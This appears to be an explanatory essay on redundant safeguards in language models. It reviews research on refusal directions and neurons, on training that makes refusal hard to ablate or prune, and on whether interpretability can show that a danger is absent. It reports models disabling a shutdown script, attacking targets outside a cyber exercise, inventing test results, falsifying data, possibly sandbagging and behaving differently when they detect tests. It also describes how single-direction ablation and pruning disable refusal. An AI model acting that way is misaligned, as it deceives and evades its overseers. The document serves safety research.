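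When safeguards share only some of their failures, the result is closer to the worst case than one might expect. In the table below, each safeguard's overall failure rate is fixed at 10%. Some of those failures come from a shared cause that disables every safeguard, and the rest are independent.

| Chance of the shared cause | Two safeguards all fail | Ten safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.00000001% |
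| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If there is a 5% chance that a shared cause makes all the safeguards fail, going from two safeguards to ten hardly helps. An attacker makes this worse by searching for such a cause, so failure rates measured on ordinary inputs can be far lower than those under attack.

### Many refusal features with one point of failure

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, studied what happens to refusal inside the model. Their method uses directions, which are patterns across the numbers in a model's internal state that can represent a concept. Earlier research had found that several directions contribute to refusal, which looks like redundancy.

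Removing a single direction was enough to disable most refusals in Llama3-8B. When Coalson and Hong ablated it, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from 2.5% to over 90%. All six kinds of jailbreak they tested also weakened this direction, by up to 83%, and this is a shared reason they succeed.

Coalson and Hong call such a system *fail-open*, because the model complies when part of its safeguard fails. They want refusal to be *fail-closed*, so that it still works after a partial failure. Their training loop has four steps:

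1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Block that direction, along with every direction found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while all these directions are blocked.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in total.

Blocking the earlier directions forces the model to build a new route to refusal in each round. But the easiest new route would be to refuse everything, so the training also penalises changes in how the model answers harmless prompts:

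total loss = refusal error with the directions blocked + λ × change in answers to harmless prompts

The directions are not blocked for the second term. In Gemma2-2B, raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, and the average success rate of the four strongest attacks from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong set λ to 1.

### How well the training worked

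They tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the six kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time before the training and 1.6% afterwards. The training reduced the success rate by 90.3% to 97.3%, depending on the model. With four other defences, attacks succeeded 2.1% to 11.1% of the time on average, although the difference from the best of these was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051).

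The trained models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% under the other defences. The original models answered about 95%. Most of the drop came from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where the rate fell from about 92% to 80%.

The best evidence for independent safeguards comes from a comparison in Llama3-8B. Coalson and Hong trained a second version that blocked only the newest direction in each round, so the model could keep using the older ones. In both versions, five of the ten directions noticeably increased refusals when added to the model's internal state on harmless prompts. But when the researchers ablated all ten, attack success reached 97% in the second version and only 1% in the fully trained one, which could still refuse without them.

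Refusal in the fully trained model must therefore rely on something besides the ten directions. The last five were barely active on any of the prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds produced mechanisms that a search for directions can't detect. They acknowledge that they can't fully explain why the method works. When they found and ablated a new refusal direction in the fully trained model, 17% of harmful requests succeeded, so refusal still depended somewhat on single directions.

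Some attacks still exploited a shared weakness. One of the six jailbreaks succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma2-9B. A different class of attack, in which the attacker controls more than the prompt, succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time against Llama3-8B. It got past nearly all of whatever routes the training had added to that model. Coalson and Hong didn't test models trained to reason at length before answering, and they warn that refusal may work differently in those.

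### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Refusal can also depend on a small share of a model's neurons. Pruning those neurons can make a model comply with harmful requests while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Two methods from August 2026 are meant to prevent this by disabling those neurons during training, so that the model learns to refuse using others.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, estimate how much each neuron supports refusal. They then switch off the top 8,000 neurons throughout training and apply 15% dropout to the rest, so that refusal can't come to depend on another small group. After training, they switch all the neurons back on. The strongest pruning attack in their main tests succeeded on 279 of 313 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B before this training and on nine afterwards.

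Most of that improvement didn't depend on combining targeted masking with dropout. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data, and versions with only one of the two, left between 21 and 38 successes. The full method left nine, so the combination accounts for only a small part of the drop from 279.

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) updates its list of important neurons every 200 training steps, using simple classifiers to find the neurons in each layer that best distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests both with these neurons working and with them set to zero. As other neurons take over this role, they join the list, and the training sets them to zero too.

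This lowered the success rate of a pruning attack on a Llama model from 89% to 4%. When the team chose the neurons only once, the rate was 29%, which suggests that refusal can move to another small group of neurons during training. But the team also used a different method to choose the neurons in that version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the list. Xie and colleagues got low attack success rates with a fixed list, perhaps because dropout stopped refusal from concentrating again.

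### Why more neurons may not mean more safeguards

Refusal can be spread over many neurons and still be disabled by removing a single direction. When Xie and colleagues ablated one refusal direction in their trained Qwen2.5-7B, 289 of the 313 harmful requests succeeded, almost as many as the 299 before training. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, training reduced the number of successes in the same test from 133 to 17. Training made little difference in the Qwen model, probably because the neurons all wrote to the same direction, so that removing it disabled them together. Gao, Quan and colleagues tested several pruning attacks and jailbreaks but not the removal of a refusal direction, so their results don't show whether NeuronGuard has the same weakness.

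They also offer a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't describe redundant safeguards. If an attacker can exploit each of s neurons with an independent probability α, the formula for a successful attack is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − α)^s

With α = 0.1 and ten neurons, this gives 65%. If the defence leaves only five of them exploitable, it gives 41%. In this formula, exploiting any one neuron is enough, so the attacker's chance of success falls when fewer neurons are exploitable. With redundant safeguards, the attacker would have to defeat all ten, and if the failures were independent, the chance would be α^s, or one in ten billion. The guarantee also depends on the attacker targeting only the neurons originally responsible for safety. The evidence that NeuronGuard spreads refusal therefore has to come from the experiments.

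### Pruning during training and restoring afterwards

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, November 2026) describes a more gradual method. The researchers identify safety neurons once, then prune them in stages, starting with the most important, while training the model to prefer the better answer in each pair. By the end, the model has to refuse without any of the original safety neurons, and the researchers then restore them all.

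They scored answers to 313 harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully useful response, then averaged the scores. The table gives the averages after a pruning attack different from the one that guided the training, and after the removal of a refusal direction.

| Model | Pruning, before | Pruning, after | Direction removed, before | Direction removed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
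| Llama-3-8B | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The method therefore helped against both kinds of damage, although the two models in the lower rows remained fairly vulnerable to pruning. It also helped against jailbreaks that were not part of the training. Across ten types of these jailbreaks, the average success rate fell from 42–69% to 13–33%, depending on the model. The trained models refused only 1–4% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

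Control experiments on Gemma-2-2B tested how much the pruning contributed, using the same pruning attack that had guided the training. The original model scored 0.71, where lower is better. The same training without pruning lowered the score to 0.52, and pruning random neurons during training lowered it to 0.50. Pruning all the safety neurons at the start lowered it to 0.38, and pruning them gradually lowered it to 0.23. Gradual pruning of the safety neurons therefore accounts for more than half of the total improvement. Random pruning added little, which suggests that random damage alone does little to spread a behaviour that depends on a small group of neurons, since it usually misses most of that group.

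An attacker who expects this defence could prune more neurons, but tripling the number of pruning rounds raised the trained Gemma model's score only from 0.23 to 0.27. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko don't consider attackers who retrain the model, however, and retraining might weaken every route to refusal at once.

### The same protection for unwanted behaviour

These training loops disable the parts of a model that currently produce a behaviour, then train the model to produce it anyway, so that other parts learn to do so. This doesn't depend on the behaviour being desirable. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko suggest using their method to spread other capabilities more widely, for example where a model performs poorly on a task. If someone did this with a dangerous capability, removing the parts that originally produced it would no longer be enough to eliminate it.

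A developer could also do this by accident. They might prune the components behind a hazardous capability and then fine-tune the model to repair the damage to its other abilities. If the repair data still contain examples of the hazardous capability, the training may rebuild it in other components. Repeating the process could leave the model with several sets of components that can each produce the capability, especially if the developer later restores the pruned ones.

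Unwanted capabilities aren't necessarily this robust by default. Refusal depended heavily on single directions and small groups of neurons until researchers trained models to reduce that dependence, and some unwanted behaviours may be just as concentrated. If several independent mechanisms can produce a behaviour, a developer trying to remove it faces the same problem as an attacker trying to disable refusal in those retrained models.

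## Are identifiable circuits needed for robustness or safety?

A developer might want to identify a model's circuits to make the model robust, to make it behave safely, to find out why it misbehaved, or to show that it has no hidden dangers. Redundancy can make circuits hard to find, but this is a problem only for purposes that require finding them. The redundant refusal training described above suggests that robustness doesn't require this, because the training made refusal harder to disable and didn't depend on identifying a refusal circuit.

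### Training a model to withstand attacks

Adversarial training makes a model robust by training it on inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used it to test whether a robust model also has smaller circuits. Seven copies of GPT-2 Small trained on another billion tokens of web text, all in the same order. One copy trained normally. For the other six, an attack adjusted each token's vector in ten small steps to increase the model's error, within a size limit, and the training reduced a mixture of two errors:

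total loss = (1 − α) × error on unaltered text + α × error under attack

The six copies used an α of 0.2 or 0.5 and a size limit between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's vector. Some models look robust only because a weak attack fails to find their errors, so Elimadi also required a one-step attack to do nearly as much damage as the ten-step attack. Four of the six copies passed, and Elimadi mainly compared the most robust of these with the normal copy.

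The attack raised the average error per token by 1.642 in the normal copy, but by only 0.362 in the robust copy. This means the typical probability of the correct next token fell to about 20% of its original value in the normal copy and to about 70% in the robust one.

The robust copy chose the right name in 99.4% of IOI sentences, compared with 99.6% for the normal copy. However, it became worse at completing a date range with a later year. Its score on this task, the probability of the acceptable years minus the probability of the others, fell from 0.671 to 0.442.

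Robustness had a downside, but it didn't require knowledge of circuits. The training rewarded only accurate predictions, with and without an attack, and Elimadi looked for circuits afterwards.

### Smaller circuits in the robust model

To find circuits for the IOI task, Elimadi used gradients to estimate how important each of the model's 32,491 connections was. Each circuit kept the most important connections, and the other connections took their values from a sentence with the two names swapped. The table shows the smallest circuit tested that reached each level of faithfulness.

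| Faithfulness required | Connections, normal model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needed a quarter as many connections as the normal model to reach 90% faithfulness and an eighth as many to reach 95%, but these ratios make the two models look more different than they are. With 1,000 connections, the normal model's circuit had a faithfulness of 87% and the robust model's had 91%. The normal model's circuit improved very slowly as more connections were added, reaching 91% with 8,000.

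The robust model's circuit reached 97% with 2,000 connections but fell to 92% with 4,000. If a circuit has to stay above 95% as it grows, the robust model needs 8,000 connections, which is half as many as the normal model needs instead of an eighth.

The advantage at high faithfulness also appeared in the other three robust copies that passed the check and in a robust model from a new pair trained on different web text. In that pair, the robust model needed 1,000 connections at 90% and 2,000 at 95%, while the normal model needed 4,000 and 8,000. The disadvantage at 70% did not appear in the new pair, where the robust model needed the smaller circuit at that level too.

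However, Elimadi trained each model once and searched for circuits on a single set of 200 sentences, so it isn't clear how much the circuit sizes vary by chance. GPT-2 Small is also a small, old model, and IOI was the only task on which the two copies performed equally well. The experiment shows that a more robust model can have smaller circuits, but not that adversarial training makes models in general easier to explain.

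These attacks changed the input and left every component working, so there was no lost component for a spare to replace. Robustness to them is therefore no reason to expect larger circuits, even though spare components could help a model withstand damage. The results don't show whether the robust model had fewer backups. Elimadi searched for backups with conditional co-ablation, but only for circuits of 10 to 14 components, which were far from faithful in both models.

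Developers also use adversarial training on the most capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September 2026, describes training against an automated attacker that uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's own tests, compared with 96.23% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On an outside benchmark that allowed 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate of attacks fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. This training requires examples of attacks, but developers don't need to identify a circuit. A persistent attacker still has a reasonable chance of success.

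### Safer behaviour without an explanation

Identifiable circuits aren't necessary for safer behaviour either. The alignment training OpenAI describes teaches mostly by example. The model works through many situations that show how to apply OpenAI's written principles, and the training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions.

OpenAI tested two models, Sol and Astra, in simulated workplace software. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of tests and Astra in 3.4%. Giving the models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation reduced these rates to 8.0% and 3.0%. OpenAI also had both models redo part of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's as seriously misaligned. The two models differ in many ways, so these results don't show how much any one training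 method contributed.

Astra still behaved badly in some tests. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

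Astra often mentioned in its written reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and the Institute couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's actions. The test would exaggerate the danger if Astra attacked only targets it had identified as simulated, whereas it would understate the danger of a model that behaved well only when it detected a test.

### Finding out why a model misbehaved

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk about the work of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none. Internal analysis overturned this result in 2025. The model had become much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

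Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal states on prompts describing a test and prompts describing a real user. They subtracted the difference while the model ran, a technique called steering. This partly suppressed evaluation awareness, and the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases, up from zero. The original result was therefore a poor guide to how the model would behave when it didn't detect a test.

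The researchers needed only a direction in the model's internal state, not a circuit showing which components produced it. Redundancy also hinders this method less than it hinders ablating single components, because many components may write a signal along the same direction, as they seem to do for refusal. If the model also represents the test in some other way, part of the signal will remain.

Some faults can be diagnosed without analysing a model's internals. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces while working towards an answer, and suspected that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority,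 the model always complied.

A circuit can still reveal faults that nobody has thought to test for. For instance, OpenAI researchers used the bracket-counting circuit in their weight-sparse transformer to correctly predict that the full model would make mistakes on very long lists, though other methods might have found the same error.

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively, but this exercise doesn't show that the tools were necessary either.

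### What laboratories relied on in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI assessed new models mainly by their behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports about 4,100 automated investigations, in which other AI models tested Mythos 5.1 in simulated situations and scored its behaviour.

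Anthropic also examined the model's internal states with a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activation at one token into a written description. An AI investigator used these descriptions to look for places where the internal states differed from what the model wrote. It reviewed conversations that monitoring had flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model.

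In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that one version won decisively in its test runs, but it had no tools for running code. A careful reader could have spotted the false claim from the conversation alone. The descriptions of the model's internal states added evidence that it was inventing the experiment rather than making an honest mistake.

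In another case, a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the model kept encouraging the user to turn to friends, family and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the descriptions suggested that the model's internal states represented the conversation as a graded exercise. If so, the model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real user.

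These descriptions suggest what information an internal state contains. They don't identify the components that put it there or show that it affects the model's answer, so they fall well short of identifying a circuit. Anthropic judged that none of the findings pointed to a significant misalignment problem. It raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low because of a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

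Anthropic later applied the kind of analysis it had used on Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview. In its assessment of that model, published in April 2026, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness that the model didn't express and inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested.

For Astra, OpenAI used behavioural tests, the repeated coding tasks and monitors that read the chain of thought. But the chain of thought had become less reliable as evidence. In one set of tests, researchers told models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as alternating upper-case and lower-case letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A model with this much control over its written reasoning may also be able to leave out signs of misbehaviour. As an alternative, OpenAI is investigating monitors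 that read internal activations.

### Is full understanding a realistic aim?

Hendrycks and Hiscott, who wrote the sceptical commentary in AI Frontiers, would not expect circuits to play a large part in these assessments. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out a lot. They argue that the omissions will include rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

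They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead. Anthropic's success in subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5 supports this recommendation, because the direction is a pattern of this kind. But their argument about length is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one behaviour, since a circuit for closing quotation marks can be short even if the model is enormous. The commentary comes close to arguing from redundancy only where it cites models' tolerance of missing layers.

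Nanda reached a similar practical conclusion after the Google DeepMind team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first, the team measured progress mainly by how well the method reconstructed a model's internal states, which was a poor measure of its usefulness. They learned more by trying it on concrete tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good for finding explanations that researchers hadn't expected, but simpler methods were better for detecting or changing a concept that researchers had already chosen.

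Nanda therefore favours picking a task that stands in for a real safety problem and judging methods by how much they help with that task. Nanda co-wrote some of the research on self-repair but does not, in the talk, give redundancy as a reason for the team's change of direction.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and a wrong assumption can go unnoticed for a long time, whereas a debugger can expose many at once. Gao also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if researchers understand why it works.

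As evidence of progress, Gao points out that the 2022 IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small contains more than two dozen attention heads, while circuits in sparse models explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, which are small parts of heads. The comparison favours the newer work, as Gao partly acknowledges, because OpenAI trained the sparse models, but not GPT-2 Small, to be interpretable. Gao also accepts that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of interpretability.

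Gao wants circuits to be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Redundancy makes this standard hard to meet, because a circuit must contain every alternative pathway to meet both conditions. Gao doesn't discuss this problem, but a commenter on the essay does. The commenter used to be more hopeful that partial explanations could support much more reliable conclusions than simpler methods, but now cites self-repair and negative heads as reasons this is hard in practice.

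Amodei has the most optimistic timetable. His goal is for Anthropic to have interpretability methods that can reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and he compares the eventual result to an MRI scan. He doesn't address redundancy in his essay either, although a scan that detected only one of several pathways to a behaviour could miss the others.

### Showing that a danger is absent

The best reason to look inside a model is that a deceptive model might pass every behavioural test. Amodei compares relying on a model's behaviour to detect deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers might reveal something, but nobody should depend on them.

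More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests. We can then be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time in situations like those tests, because a higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure. But if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, this limit doesn't apply outside tests.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, faced this difficulty with Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo also had only three days for its evaluation, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

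A model might also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms so that its developers underestimate what it can do. Anthropic checked 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results, but this check did not include the model's internal states. Transformer, an AI news publication, quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

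Circuits that may be incomplete can't fill this gap. If researchers found a circuit for deception and showed that it was inactive, the model could still deceive people through another pathway. Searching again and finding nothing would make such a pathway less likely but wouldn't rule it out, for the same reason that Punzo and colleagues couldn't exclude a second animacy circuit. Nanda thinks that fully reverse-engineering a model to prove it contains no deception is too narrow a goal for the field.

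Redundancy should be less of a problem for monitoring a behaviour than for removing it, because removal has to disable every pathway, while a monitor has to detect only one that is active. If two components carry the same warning signal at the same time, reading either is enough. The monitor fails if the model can produce the behaviour through a pathway that doesn't carry this signal. That may become more likely if developers train the model against the monitor, because the training could favour such a pathway.

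Internal analysis can therefore give good evidence that a problem exists, but much weaker evidence that there is none. It can also make behavioural tests more informative, as it did for Sonnet 4.5. But if the tests with steering had also found nothing, Anthropic could not have concluded that the model was safe, because some evaluation awareness might have remained.

To show that a danger is absent, developers would need good reason to believe that every pathway to the harmful behaviour passes through something they can monitor, though they wouldn't need to explain every component. Current circuit methods can't guarantee such complete coverage, even for simple behaviours in GPT-2 Small.
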